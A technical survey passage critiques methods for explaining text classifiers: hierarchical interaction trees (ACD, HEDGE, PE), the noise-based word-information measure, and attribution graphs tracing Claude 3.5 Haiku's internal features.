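ACD ranks joins by the rise in score, which Singh and colleagues call an interaction, but this rise also includes the new word's own effect. The second model introduced at the start has no interactions and simply adds −6 for "not", +1 for "very" and +2 for "good". ACD still extends "good" to "very good" first, because "very" adds 1 by itself. So ACD makes the same first join whether or not the model negates anything.

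The other procedures also return a complete tree for a model without interactions. Every possible join scores zero, so the tree's shape depends on the order in which the program checks them. Readers need the interaction strength at each node to know whether the shape means anything.

### Top-down or bottom-up

Chen and colleagues also tried merging spans from the bottom up with their own interaction score and found that it worked worse. They argue that the lower levels contain more spans, which makes the interaction scores less accurate, and that these errors accumulate as later joins build on earlier ones. They illustrate this with an LSTM and the phrase "a waste of good performance". The bottom-up tree joined "waste" and "good" only at the root, while the top-down tree had "waste of good" as a separate, negative phrase at an intermediate level.

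One sentence is weak evidence, and the argument applies mainly to their approximation, which masks all but two neighbouring spans. For the first join in a 20-word text, it would mask 16 words throughout. The first cut from the top splits the whole text into two pieces, so there is nothing else to mask. HE with masking measures each interaction with all the other words in place, so it doesn't have this problem at the bottom of the tree.

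Errors can also accumulate from the top down. Once HEDGE cuts between two words, no lower node can contain both of them. If the first cut wrongly separates two words that interact, the explanation shows their interaction only at the root, mixed with everything else.

### Do neighbours have to join first?

ACD, HEDGE and the interaction trees all follow the adjacency rule. The rule keeps every node readable as an unbroken phrase and greatly reduces the number of candidates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes words usually interact most strongly with their neighbours.

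Ju and colleagues make two arguments against the adjacency rule. First, a Transformer's attention layer computes the relations between all positions in parallel, so nothing in the design favours neighbouring words. Second, some tasks require comparing distant words. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In one of their examples, about a buffet, the decision depends on matching "available" in one sentence with "has a" in the other. Under the adjacency rule, these words can be combined only in a node that includes everything between them. The same problem can arise within a single review, as in "the band's courage in the face of official repression is inspiring", where six words separate "courage" from "is inspiring". Boyle and colleagues also consider dropping the rule an improvement, because modern networks can relate distant words.

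The first argument shows only what a Transformer can do. Zhang and colleagues also checked what trained models learn to do, using SST-2. After choosing the best pair of neighbours for each merge, they calculated a similar density for every pair of groups that weren't neighbours. The table shows the percentage of cases in which one of those distant pairs was stronger than the chosen neighbours. ELMo is a pretrained network built from LSTMs that read in both directions.

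| Merge | BERT | ELMo | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 2nd | 0 | 6 | 2 | 13 |
| 3rd | 0 | 12 | 2 | 19 |
| 4th | 3 | 15 | 7 | 15 |
| 5th | 3 | 16 | 7 | 14 |

BERT, the only Transformer in the table, broke the rule least often. If attention made neighbours unimportant, one would expect BERT to break it most often.

The test slightly favours neighbours, because the denominator for a distant pair includes up to four interactions with surrounding groups, compared with two for a neighbouring pair, and a larger denominator lowers the density. Even so, "not" and "good" in the running example have a density of 0.57, more than twice the 0.26 of "not very". Zhang and colleagues would therefore count merging "not" with "very" as an error. They also define a measure of the interaction that a merge leaves out, but it includes only neighbours, so it is 0 for "not very" even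 though "not" interacts five times as strongly with "good" as with "very".

Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) similarly found in *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* that nearby words interact more strongly when BERT and GPT-2 predict words in Wikipedia text. They measured the interaction between pairs of tokens, using padding as the mask. In both models, the interaction fell steadily as the tokens got farther apart, and distance mattered more than any other factor they examined.

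In BERT, token pairs with a closer grammatical link interacted more than other pairs at the same distance, especially when the tokens were far apart in the sentence. This pattern was weaker in GPT-2. Words in the same idiom, such as "break a leg", also tended to interact more than other pairs. The adjacency rule is therefore reasonable on average, but it will sometimes separate words that grammar connects, and those are often the cases that a hierarchical explanation should show.

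Neither of these studies tested inference between two sentences, where the case against the rule is strongest. Ju and colleagues tested it on BERT. They compared HE with a version that could join only neighbours, judging both by how far BERT's prediction fell after they removed the top-scored words. HE did better on both inference and SST-2. On inference, a version that joined groups at random barely improved on plain word scores, so having more groups to choose from doesn't explain the result.

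The SST-2 result is surprising if BERT's distant pairs are the strongest in at most 3% of merges. The likely reason is that the two teams measure strength differently. Zhang and colleagues average over contexts and divide by the size of the words' own effects. HE uses the raw change in the full sentence, which favours pairs of influential words wherever they are. So how much the rule loses on short reviews depends on the measure, but there is little reason to keep it for pairs of sentences.

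Dropping the rule makes the explanation harder to read. The groups still form a tree, but its branches would cross if drawn above the sentence. Ju and colleagues instead show one row per merge, with only the new group and its score.

### What every tree leaves out

In any tree, two groups are either separate or one contains the other. "Not good" and "very good" share "good", but neither contains the other, so no tree can include both. In the running example, joining any pair first therefore rules out the other two pairs. A binary tree over 20 words has 39 nodes, but 20 words can form more than a million groups. A better procedure can choose more useful nodes, but it can't remove these limits.

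The omission also affects any word scores computed from the tree. *ShapBPT* (2026), an image method, uses Owen values, which adapt Shapley values to players already organised in teams. Its approximation considers only combinations that keep the teams in other branches intact. In the tree that joins "very good", the method would add "not" either to nothing or to the whole of "very good", which gives "not" a score of −3. In the tree that joins "not very", "not" would score −2.5, even though the model is the same.

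One way around the limit is to show influences between words instead of nested groups, as Baniecki and colleagues do with meta-attributions. The effects of "not" and "very" on "good" can then appear side by side. But this approach covers only pairs of words, so a reader no longer sees how phrases build up to the decision.

### What a tree costs

The next table estimates how many times each procedure has to run the classifier for a 20-word text.

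| Method | Runs | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| ACD | up to 210 | one per unbroken phrase |
| HE with masking | about 1,200 | 3 × 20² |
| HEDGE | up to about 3,000 | 190 cuts, up to 16 runs each |
| Interaction tree | about 76,000 for the first merge | 19 pairs, 1,000 samples, 4 runs each |

ACD requires the least computation of the four methods, but when it uses CD as its scorer, it is the only one that needs access to the network's internals.

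Ju and colleagues also built a version of HE on LIME, a method that masks words at random and fits a linear model to the results. They ran BERT on 2,000 masked versions of each text. To score a word when a group of other words is absent, they refitted the linear model using only the versions in which that group was masked. This requires no new runs of BERT and avoids mistaking random variation between samples for an interaction, but each refit uses only about half the data. They also stopped after ten layers to save time.

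### Faster methods

A different team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, tried to speed up the search without the adjacency rule. PE (Poincaré Explanation) first maps BERT's word vectors into hyperbolic space, a curved space in which tree-like structures fit well. It does this with two trained projections. One places texts with the same label near a common point. The other is trained on parsed sentences, so that a word's distance from the centre matches its depth in the grammatical tree. PE then gives each pair of words $j$ and $k$ a cost:

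$$e_{jk} = -\tilde{\phi}(j,k) + \alpha_1 d(j,k) + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_2\,(\text{depth}_j + \text{depth}_k)$$

Here $\tilde{\phi}(j,k)$ is the drop in the predicted class's output when both words are removed, $d$ is the distance between them in the first projection, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ weight the other terms. PE sorts the pairs and joins the lowest-valued first, much like an algorithm for connecting towns with the shortest total length of road.

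PE doesn't subtract the words' separate effects from the first term, so the term measures a pair's contribution rather than the interaction between its words. PE can therefore join two influential words early even if they act independently. In the running example, with both $\alpha$ values at zero and "negative" as the predicted class, removing "not" and "very" lowers the score by 5, while removing either other pair lowers it by 3. PE would join "not very" first, even though "not" and "good" interact far more strongly.

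The grammatical term raises a different worry. For the question "What is the temperature at the center of the earth?", adding this term put "center" in a group with "temperature" and "earth". Chen, Li and colleagues find the new tree more convincing. But they trained the projection to reproduce a parser's trees, so a grammatical-looking result is partly a product of that training. BERT's vectors may contain grammatical information that the classifier doesn't use for this decision.

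On Yelp reviews, PE took a reported average of 2.2 seconds per text, compared with 16.2 for HE with masking, 20.4 for HE with LIME and 70.3 for HEDGE. These averages exclude the time spent training the projections, and they look too short for the full procedures. The reviews have an average listed length of 256, which makes over 32,000 pairs, and one graphics card can't run BERT on that many texts of this length in 2.2 seconds, so the timed code probably used shortcuts. The complexity analysis also treats HEDGE as a sampling method, although the published algorithm doesn't sample. The ranking may well be right, but the exact ratios are doubtful.

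Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models*, save time by not checking every interaction. Their method, HETSG, first finds an important position in the text and then determines the direction in which it interacts. They report that it was faster than earlier methods and competitive in quality on six datasets and three models. Any search of this kind may miss two words that matter only in combination, because if neither looks important in the first step, the search never examines them in the second.

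For long documents, the existing division into paragraphs and sentences can replace the search. *AttriBoT* (2024) removes one paragraph at a time, keeps only the paragraphs with the largest effects, and then removes one sentence at a time from this shortened text. With ten paragraphs of ten sentences each, scoring every sentence directly takes 100 runs on the full text. Keeping two paragraphs reduces this to 10 runs on the full text and 20 on a text one fifth as long.

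This shortcut assumes that the sentences' separate effects roughly add up to the effect of removing the whole paragraph. That is reasonable when each sentence contributes its own facts, but it fails when one sentence reverses another, as "not" reverses "good".

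## Measuring how much of each word a layer keeps

A tree built by masking shows which words a model combines, but not where in the network it combines them. Guan and colleagues proposed a measure called word information, which estimates how much of each input word one could still recover from a hidden state. Repeating the estimate at every layer gives a grid, with one row per layer and one column per word, that shows which words become less recoverable in later layers.

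The estimate comes from adding random noise to a word's vector. The more noise it takes to change the hidden state noticeably, the less of that word the layer has kept.

### From a corpus to a single word

Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty. The mutual information between the input $X$ and a hidden state $S$ is the uncertainty about the input that disappears when one learns the state:

$$\mathrm{MI}(X;S) = H(X) - H(X\mid S)$$

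$H(X)$ is the same for every layer, so Guan and colleagues treat it as a constant and concentrate on $H(X\mid S)$, the information that the layer has discarded. They break this down from the corpus to a sentence, and from a sentence to its words:

$$H(X\mid S) = \int p(s)\,H(X\mid s)\,ds, \qquad H(X\mid s) = \sum_i H(X_i\mid s)$$

The formula on the left averages over all hidden states, each of which comes from a particular sentence. The formula on the right adds up the uncertainty about each word, which is correct only if the words are independent given $s$.

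Nobody can calculate $H(X_i\mid s)$ directly, because that would require knowing every input that leads to a given state. Guan and colleagues approximate it with noise. They add Gaussian noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each word's vector of $K$ numbers, with standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and look for the values of $\sigma$ that minimise this loss:

$$L(\sigma) = -\sum_i \log\sigma_i + \frac{1}{K\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\lVert\Phi(x+\varepsilon)-s\rVert^2}{\sigma_S^2}\right]$$

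Here $\Phi$ is the part of the network up to the chosen layer, $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of that layer's hidden states, and $\lambda$ sets how much disturbance is acceptable. The first term rewards large noise, and the second penalises any change in the state. The result is roughly the most noise that each word tolerates, which gives the entropy:

$$H(X_i\mid s) \approx \frac{K}{2}\log(2\pi e) + K\log\sigma_i$$

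### A case to solve by hand

Suppose each word is a single number and the hidden state is $s = a_1x_1 + a_2x_2$. The noise then changes $s$ by $a_1\varepsilon_1 + a_2\varepsilon_2$, whose mean square is $a_1^2\sigma_1^2 + a_2^2\sigma_2^2$. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$-\frac{1}{\sigma_i} + \frac{2a_i^2\sigma_i}{\lambda\sigma_S^2} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2}}\;\frac{\sigma_S}{|a_i|}$$

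If the first word has a weight of 4 and the second a weight of 1, the second word's tolerance is four times the first's. The state therefore leaves two bits less entropy about the first word than about the second.

If every weight becomes ten times larger, $\sigma_S$ also becomes ten times larger, so the tolerances stay the same. But the gradients, which here equal the weights, grow tenfold. This difference is the main argument for coherency, the requirement that scores be comparable across layers and models.

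A tutorial for the released code, Microsoft's *Understand your NLP models*, runs the method on a weighted sum of five random vectors. The table shows the resulting tolerances.

| Weight | Learned $\sigma$ | $\sigma$ times the size of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00315 | 0.0315 |
| 20 | 0.00157 | 0.0314 |
| 5 | 0.00634 | 0.0317 |
| −20 | 0.00157 | 0.0315 |
| −10 | 0.00313 | 0.0313 |

The last column is nearly constant, as the formula predicts. The weights 20 and −20 get the same tolerance, so the measure doesn't show whether a word pushes the state up or down.

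### How far coherency and generality go

Guan and colleagues chose mutual information partly because Kinney and Atwal proved in 2014 that it measures the strength of a relationship regardless of its form. But in the linear case, the protection against rescaling comes entirely from dividing by $\sigma_S$, and dividing the gradient by $\sigma_S$ would give the same protection.

Even in a nonlinear network, $\sigma_i$ is inversely proportional to the overall size of the state's gradient with respect to word $i$ when the noise is small enough for the network's response to be nearly linear. The measure and the gradient size rank words differently only when the noise is too large for that. Guan and colleagues compared their measure with raw gradients, so their experiments don't show how much it improves on normalised gradients.

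Dividing by $\sigma_S$ also corrects for rescaling only when every hidden unit is scaled by the same factor. Suppose the hidden state has two units, one equal to $x_1$ and the other to $x_2$, so both words have the same tolerance. If we multiply the first unit by ten and divide the weights applied to it by ten, the model gives the same output for every input, but the first word's tolerance becomes a tenth of the second's.

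A published test of coherency misses this problem because it rescales every unit in a layer equally, and the normalisation handles that case. In *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019) divided all the weights in one layer of an image network by four and multiplied those in the next layer by four. Their version of the measure didn't change, while the gradient maps did.

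The definition of word information also meets Guan and colleagues' second criterion, generality, because $\Phi$ can come from any architecture. They object that gradient methods need a network with smooth activations. But in practice people usually find $\sigma$ by gradient descent through the network, which has much the same requirement. The descent is also slow, taking 5,000 steps in the tutorial even for a weighted sum.

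### What a layer keeps of "unhappiness"

A hidden state might record that a word expresses a negative emotion without recording which word it was. To detect this, Guan and colleagues compare the actual word with the other words that belong to a concept $c$:

$$r_{i,c} = \log p(x_i\mid s) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\in X_c}\big[\log p(x'\mid s)\big]$$

Here $X_c$ is the set of vectors for the concept's words. (The original definition first compares both terms with random words, but that baseline cancels.) A small $r_{i,c}$ means that the state barely distinguishes the word from others in the concept, so it keeps mostly the attribute they share.

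They applied this to "unhappiness" in "domestic tension and unhappiness", with concepts such as "negative emotion" and "noun" from a database of word categories. The values fell in later layers. In three of their four models, the network used "negative emotion" more than any other attribute. They concluded that later layers rely more on attributes and less on the specific word.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks. If $p$ is the Gaussian that the method fits, the formula simplifies to

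$$r_{i,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{x'\in X_c}\lVert x'-x_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma_i^2}$$

The numerator depends only on the input vectors, so the concepts have the same ranking in every layer. The values fall in later layers only because $\sigma_i$ rises. The measure can show that "unhappiness" starts out close to other words for negative emotions, but not that a later layer selects this attribute.

### Three checks by eye

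Guan and colleagues compared word information with three other methods: gradients, a perturbation method from image research, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes a score backwards through the network and divides it among the units of each layer.

The most informative comparison used a two-layer LSTM with attention, trained to reverse strings of the letters a, b, c and d, which reached 81.21% test accuracy. To reverse a string, a model has to track the letters it has already produced and find its place in the original. The word-information map showed the model doing both. At one step, the hidden state mainly kept two letters from the output so far and three from the input. Gradients and perturbation showed a similar but less clear pattern, and LRP showed no clear one.

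The next comparison used a four-layer LSTM trained on SST-2. Word information fell gradually from layer to layer, which the paper interprets as the model focusing on the most important words. The perturbation map showed a similar but noisier trend, while gradients and LRP showed no consistent one. The right answer wasn't known in advance, as it was for the reversed strings, so the smooth decline isn't evidence that the measure is correct.

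They also compared Transformers trained with different amounts of regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With the strongest penalty, the last hidden layer kept only "rare" from a sentence praising a film as a "rare bird". With half that penalty, it also kept "charm" but still lost "memorable". Guan and colleagues suggest that losing such words may explain these models' lower accuracy, and that developers could use the measure to choose a weaker penalty. Developers could also choose the penalty from the accuracy.

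Guan and colleagues draw all three conclusions by looking at saliency maps, which are coloured grids of scores, for a few inputs. They don't evaluate the maps numerically or change the supposedly discarded words to see whether the model's output stays the same.

### Where the noise model breaks down

The independence assumption fails even for a simple sum. Let $s = x_1 + x_2$, where both words vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knew only the sum would still be uncertain about each word, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Yet with $\lambda = 0.01$, each word's tolerance is 0.1, which wrongly suggests that the state records both words precisely. Learning $s$ makes the words dependent, because a change in one must be matched by an opposite change in the other to leave the sum the same. Independent noise can't represent such matched changes, such as raising $x_1$ by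 1 and lowering $x_2$ by 1.

Ma and colleagues distinguish how much of the input a layer uses to compute its state from how well the input can be rebuilt from that state. They estimate the first with noise, much as Guan and colleagues do, and the second by training another network to rebuild the input. They illustrate the difference with a similar sum, in which every input affects the result but none can be recovered from it. Word information is therefore closer to a measure of how strongly the state depends on a word than of how much of the word could be recovered.

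The noise also has the same size in all $K$ directions of a word's vector. A layer might keep only whether a word is positive, which could be a single direction out of 768. Changes in the other 767 directions then wouldn't affect the layer, but the method has to use one compromise value of $\sigma$ for all of them. We can't tell from that value whether a layer keeps one attribute exactly or every attribute vaguely. Words are also separate points in this space, so most noisy vectors don't correspond to any word, and the network may respond to them oddly, as it can to masked text.

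Because $\sigma$ is in the same units as the word vectors, it is hard to compare between models. Multiplying the word vectors by ten and dividing the first layer's weights by ten leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but makes $\sigma$ ten times larger. In theory, $H(X)$ would rise by the same amount as $H(X\mid S)$, so the mutual information would stay the same. But Guan and colleagues leave out $H(X)$ as a constant, and it is constant only within one model, because each model has its own word vectors. Microsoft's tutorial recommends setting a noise-scale parameter to ten times the vectors' standard deviation, but it still reports $\sigma$ in the vectors' own units. Dividing $\sigma$ by that standard deviation would fix the simplest case, where all the vectors are scaled by the same factor.

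The entropy also depends on the length of the vectors. In the layer comparison, the LSTM used word vectors of 768 numbers and the Transformers used vectors of 256, so doubling $\sigma$ adds 768 bits per word for the LSTM and 256 for the Transformers. Maps of $\sigma$ itself, such as those of Guan and colleagues, avoid this problem.

### Whether anything is lost at all

A more basic objection comes from a dispute over how neural networks learn. Some researchers had reported that networks first gain information about their input during training and then lose it, and argued that this loss, called compression, helps them generalise to new data. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, replied that the amount of this information is usually infinite. A network without internal randomness computes its hidden state exactly from the input, so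 if the values are continuous, the state can carry unlimited detail. To get a finite number, researchers round the values into bins or add noise that the network doesn't contain.

Text is discrete, so the mutual information is finite, but it is still uninformative. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, show that for discrete inputs and strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information equals the input's entropy, $H(X)$, for almost any choice of weights. They illustrate this with a small network and 4,096 equally likely inputs. With large bins, the estimate varies during training, but as the bins shrink, it approaches $\ln 4096 \approx 8.3$ throughout.

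In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved a similar result for generative Transformers. If the activation functions are smooth and training starts from random weights, different prompts produce different hidden states at the last token with probability 1. In billions of comparisons across six language models, they found no two prompts with the same state. They also recovered the exact text from the hidden states at a single layer by working from left to right, trying tokens at each position until one reproduced the observed state.

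Strictly speaking, then, such a model never discards a word like "to" or "the". A CNN can, because max-pooling keeps only each filter's strongest response. For a smooth Transformer, a rising $\sigma$ means that the word's effect on the layer has become small relative to the layer's normal variation. This is still useful to know, but the result depends on the kind of noise and on what counts as normal variation. Saxe and colleagues make the same objection to added noise in general. Two networks can compute the same function yet respond differently to the noise, so mutual information is no longer a "common currency" for comparing architectures. The example with one unit rescaled by ten shows that the objection also applies to word information.

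The estimate can also reflect the choice of activation function. Saxe and colleagues reproduced the reported compression in networks with tanh, but not in networks with ReLU. As its weights grow, a tanh unit outputs values close to −1 or 1 for almost every input, and rounding leaves only about one bit. According to *Information Bottleneck* (2021), defenders of the original theory replied that Saxe and colleagues had estimated mutual information incorrectly. But a better estimator can't help if the true value is infinite or constant. Goldfeld and colleagues found that the binned estimates actually measured how closely the hidden states of similar inputs cluster.

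Guan and colleagues observed the same rise and fall while training an LSTM and concluded that the model first passes on as much information as possible and then discards what is unimportant. However, an LSTM's gates and tanh functions saturate as its weights grow. A saturated unit barely responds to noise in the current sentence but still varies a lot across the dataset, which makes $\sigma$ larger. Saturation could therefore explain at least part of the apparent loss of information.

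### Information kept is not contribution

A layer can keep a word that does not affect the decision. Suppose a hidden state stores $x_1$ in one unit and $x_2$ in another. Both words have the same word information, but if the classifier uses only the first unit, $x_2$ contributes nothing to the output. Guan and colleagues distinguish their measure from word importance and describe it as the network's confidence in using each word.

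The distinction still matters when the hidden state is the final score itself. The score table for "not very good" fits the formula

$$v = 2g + eg - 4ng - 2neg$$

where $n$, $e$ and $g$ are 1 when "not", "very" and "good" are present and 0 when they are absent. With all three words present, the slopes are −6 for "not", −1 for "very" and −3 for "good", the same numbers that masking gave. For small noise, the tolerances are therefore in the ratio 1 to 6 to 2. Word information would correctly show that the score depends most on "not", but a reader wouldn't learn that "not" lowers the score, or that it does so by reversing "good".

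### From words to phrases

DeepNLPVis, the interactive tool that Li and colleagues built for text classifiers, addresses both of these gaps. To find out which class a word supports, it adds noise to that word's hidden state at a given layer and measures the effect on the prediction. The user picks two classes, $p$ and $q$, and the tool computes a score $s$ that is near 1 for $p$ and near 0 for $q$. The average change is

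$$\Delta s_i = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon_i}\left[\frac{\phi(h_i+\varepsilon_i)-s}{\sigma_s}\right]$$

where $h_i$ is the word's hidden state, $\phi$ is the rest of the network, and $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation of the score. The size of $\Delta s_i$ is the word's contribution. If noise raises the score, the word was supporting $q$, and if it lowers the score, the word was supporting $p$.

As printed, this formula can miss a dependence on $h$, because positive and negative noise are equally likely and their effects can cancel. Suppose $\phi(h) = 3h$ and $h = 1$. Noise of +0.5 raises the output from 3 to 4.5, and noise of −0.5 lowers it to 1.5, so the average change is zero even though the output depends entirely on $h$. The average does detect curvature, or the effect of noise large enough to wipe out the word. Words with a $\Delta s_i$ between −0.02 and 0.02 count as irrelevant to either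 class. Experts chose this threshold by checking that words such as "ipo" came out as relevant to business news and words such as "time" as irrelevant. This makes the display more plausible but not more faithful.

To find phrases, DeepNLPVis computes a context vector for each word at each layer. Its entries measure how much information the word's hidden state contains about every word in the input:

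$$c_{ij} = \mathrm{MI}(w_j;\,h_i)$$

In an early layer, the state for "good" in "a good movie" contains information only about "good", so its context vector might be (0, 1, 0), and the vector for "movie" might be (0, 0, 1). After the two states absorb information from each other, the vectors might be (0.1, 0.5, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.4, 0.5). The tool groups neighbouring words with similar context vectors into a phrase and uses each layer's groups as the starting point for the next layer. For words that aren't neighbours, it measures how much information passes from one word's state to another's in the next layer, and draws the strongest links as curves. In one example, "good" turns negative at layer 6, just as it absorbs information from "n't".

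The result resembles a tree spread over the layers, but DeepNLPVis groups words into a phrase when their hidden states draw on the same parts of the input, whether or not their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. It doesn't calculate interactions between the words or give the phrase a score, but colours the phrase with the main colour of its words. A link from "n't" followed by a change of colour suggests negation, but confirming this would require changing the link and running the model again.

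Li and colleagues illustrate the tool with a BERT model processing a sarcastic review. The review says that if this script was the best a contest received, the rejected ones must be terrible. At layer 6, the words around "best" formed a positive phrase. At layer 7, the phrase received information from "if" and turned negative.

The same expert used the tool to look for the causes of BERT's errors. BERT treated "dvd" as negative, apparently because it occurred in 39 negative training sentences and only 14 positive ones. After the expert removed "dvd" and one other word from the training data and corrected two labels, BERT got eight previously misclassified sentences right. The expert also noticed that words such as "love" contributed little in the last layers, and added a small trainable module there. Accuracy rose from 93.23% to 93.92%, which was probably a gain of six sentences, since these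 percentages match 813 and 819 correct answers on SST-2's 872 validation sentences. It is hard to credit this gain to the explanation because no comparison model got the same module without the tool's help.

### Later versions of the measure

Most follow-up work on the noise-based measure has dealt with images. *Verifiability and Predictability* (2019) applied it to networks that process three-dimensional point clouds. To make layers easier to compare, Ma and colleagues normalise by the change that a small, fixed amount of noise causes at the current input, instead of by the variance over the dataset. They adjust $\lambda$ until the disturbance is the same multiple of that change in every layer.

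If a layer responds half as strongly to every word, the disturbance and the scale it is measured against both shrink, so the tolerances stay the same. For small noise, the revised measure therefore shows how unevenly a layer treats the parts of its input, not how much it keeps overall.

*Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) uses the measure in a way that only requires it to show that a network discards some parts of an input more than others. The paper studies distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a larger one. It counts "knowledge points", the parts of an input that a network discards much less than the background. On bird photographs, a network that learned from a larger one had about 37 knowledge points on the bird, compared with 25.5 for the same network trained from scratch. The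 paper also tests the idea on sentiment classification and question answering. The count requires people to mark which parts of the input are background, which is much clearer in a photograph than in a sentence.

*Staying True to Your Word* (2020) avoids Gaussian noise by adapting a method that Voita and colleagues had used on Transformers. The method sorts the word vectors and the hidden states into many clusters, then calculates the mutual information between the cluster labels. This removes the need for $\lambda$ and the independence assumption, but the result depends on the number of clusters. The method also needs many examples, up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words, so it describes how a layer treats words in general and can't explain a single decision.

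## Tracing how internal features combine words

Word information shows how strongly a layer depends on each word, but not what the layer computes from the words. To find the intermediate steps, researchers look for patterns inside the network that correspond to recognisable concepts and trace how one pattern affects another. They then change a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected.

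### From Dallas to Austin

Anthropic's chat model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer, or it might first identify Texas and then recall its capital. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with an attribution graph, which shows which internal features drive which others on a single prompt.

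A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), explains how to build one. Besides attention layers, a Transformer has feed-forward layers, which process each position separately using thousands of units called neurons. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, which makes it hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a substitute with far more units, called features, only a few of which are active at any time:

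$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\,a^{k}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the substitute's copy of the feed-forward output. JumpReLU outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training penalises copying errors and encourages few active features. The largest substitute for Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

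The graph for a prompt then takes five steps:

1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, the divisors in its layer normalisation, and the features' activations.
2. Put the features in place of the feed-forward layers, and add an "error node" wherever their output differs from the original. The two models now match exactly on this prompt.
3. Hold the attention weights and divisors fixed. Each feature's input is now a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and node $s$ contributes $A_{s\to t} = a_s w_{s\to t}$ to node $t$, where $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection.
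4. Delete the nodes and links that have little influence on the output.
5. Read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group features that play the same role.

For the Dallas prompt, the main part of the result looks like this:

```
Dallas  ──►  Texas  ──────────┐
                              ├──►  say Austin  ──►  "Austin"
capital ──►  say a capital  ──┘
```

Lindsey and colleagues tested this explanation by pushing groups of features below zero in the original model. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model produce words that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

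The swap is the best evidence for the intermediate step, because the real model gave the new answer that this step predicts. It doesn't rule out memorisation altogether, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that a shortcut operates alongside the two-step route.

### Links that add, features that don't

The links into a feature add up, but words often interact, as "not" and "good" do. In the graph, part of that interaction comes from the feature's threshold. For example, if "say Austin" has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from "Texas" and 2 from "say a capital", it needs both inputs to activate (the numbers are invented).

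| Active inputs | Total input | Activation of "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 0 |
| say a capital | 2 | 0 |
| both | 5 | 5 |

Neither input has any effect alone, so the whole activation of 5 comes from their interaction. The graph shows two separate links, of 3 and 2, but it would show the same links if the feature simply added its inputs. Telling the two cases apart requires removing an input and running the model again.

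Adding inputs also limits what a feature can compute in one step, as Ameisen and colleagues show for arithmetic. A feature that responds to both 1+4 and 2+3 must also respond to 1+3 or 2+4, because the two pairs of sums contain the same four numbers. In Haiku they found features that avoid this limit by responding to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9. Those features then activate others that represent the last digit of the answer.

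The same argument applies to negation. A hypothetical "positive" feature should respond to "good" and "not bad" but not to "bad" or "not good". If each word contributes a fixed amount to the feature's input, the inputs for "good" and "not bad" add up to the same total as those for "bad" and "not good". The first two inputs therefore can't both exceed the threshold while the other two stay below it. The network needs an intermediate feature, such as one for "not bad", or a change in its attention weights.

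### What the graph leaves out

The error nodes guarantee the exact match with the original model, so the match does not prove that the graph is right. When the features ran in every layer without error nodes, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model on only 50% of the test prompts. These were prompts that the 18-layer model got right with less than 80% confidence.

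A better check is to make the same change in both models and compare the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. The graphs are therefore useful for deciding what to test, but less reliable for predicting effects many layers away.

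Some published tests are also easier to pass than they look. The procedure for changing features holds the earlier layers at preset values, so some effects on other features are guaranteed to match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output.

The graph also doesn't explain why attention selects particular words, because the method treats attention weights as fixed. For example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention weights through pairs of features.

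These graphs also leave out inactive features. If "not" works by switching off a feature for "good", the graph of "not good" won't contain that feature, even though its absence may explain the output. Researchers can look for such features by comparing the prompt with a version that lacks "not", but they first need to suspect that the negation matters.

Error nodes can't be interpreted. When a request for malicious software was written in scrambled letters, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

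Simplifying the graph loses more information. On one prompt about an acronym, the default settings kept 55 nodes, and features accounted for 70% of the input to the important nodes. Keeping 236 nodes raised this to 87% but made the graph harder to read.

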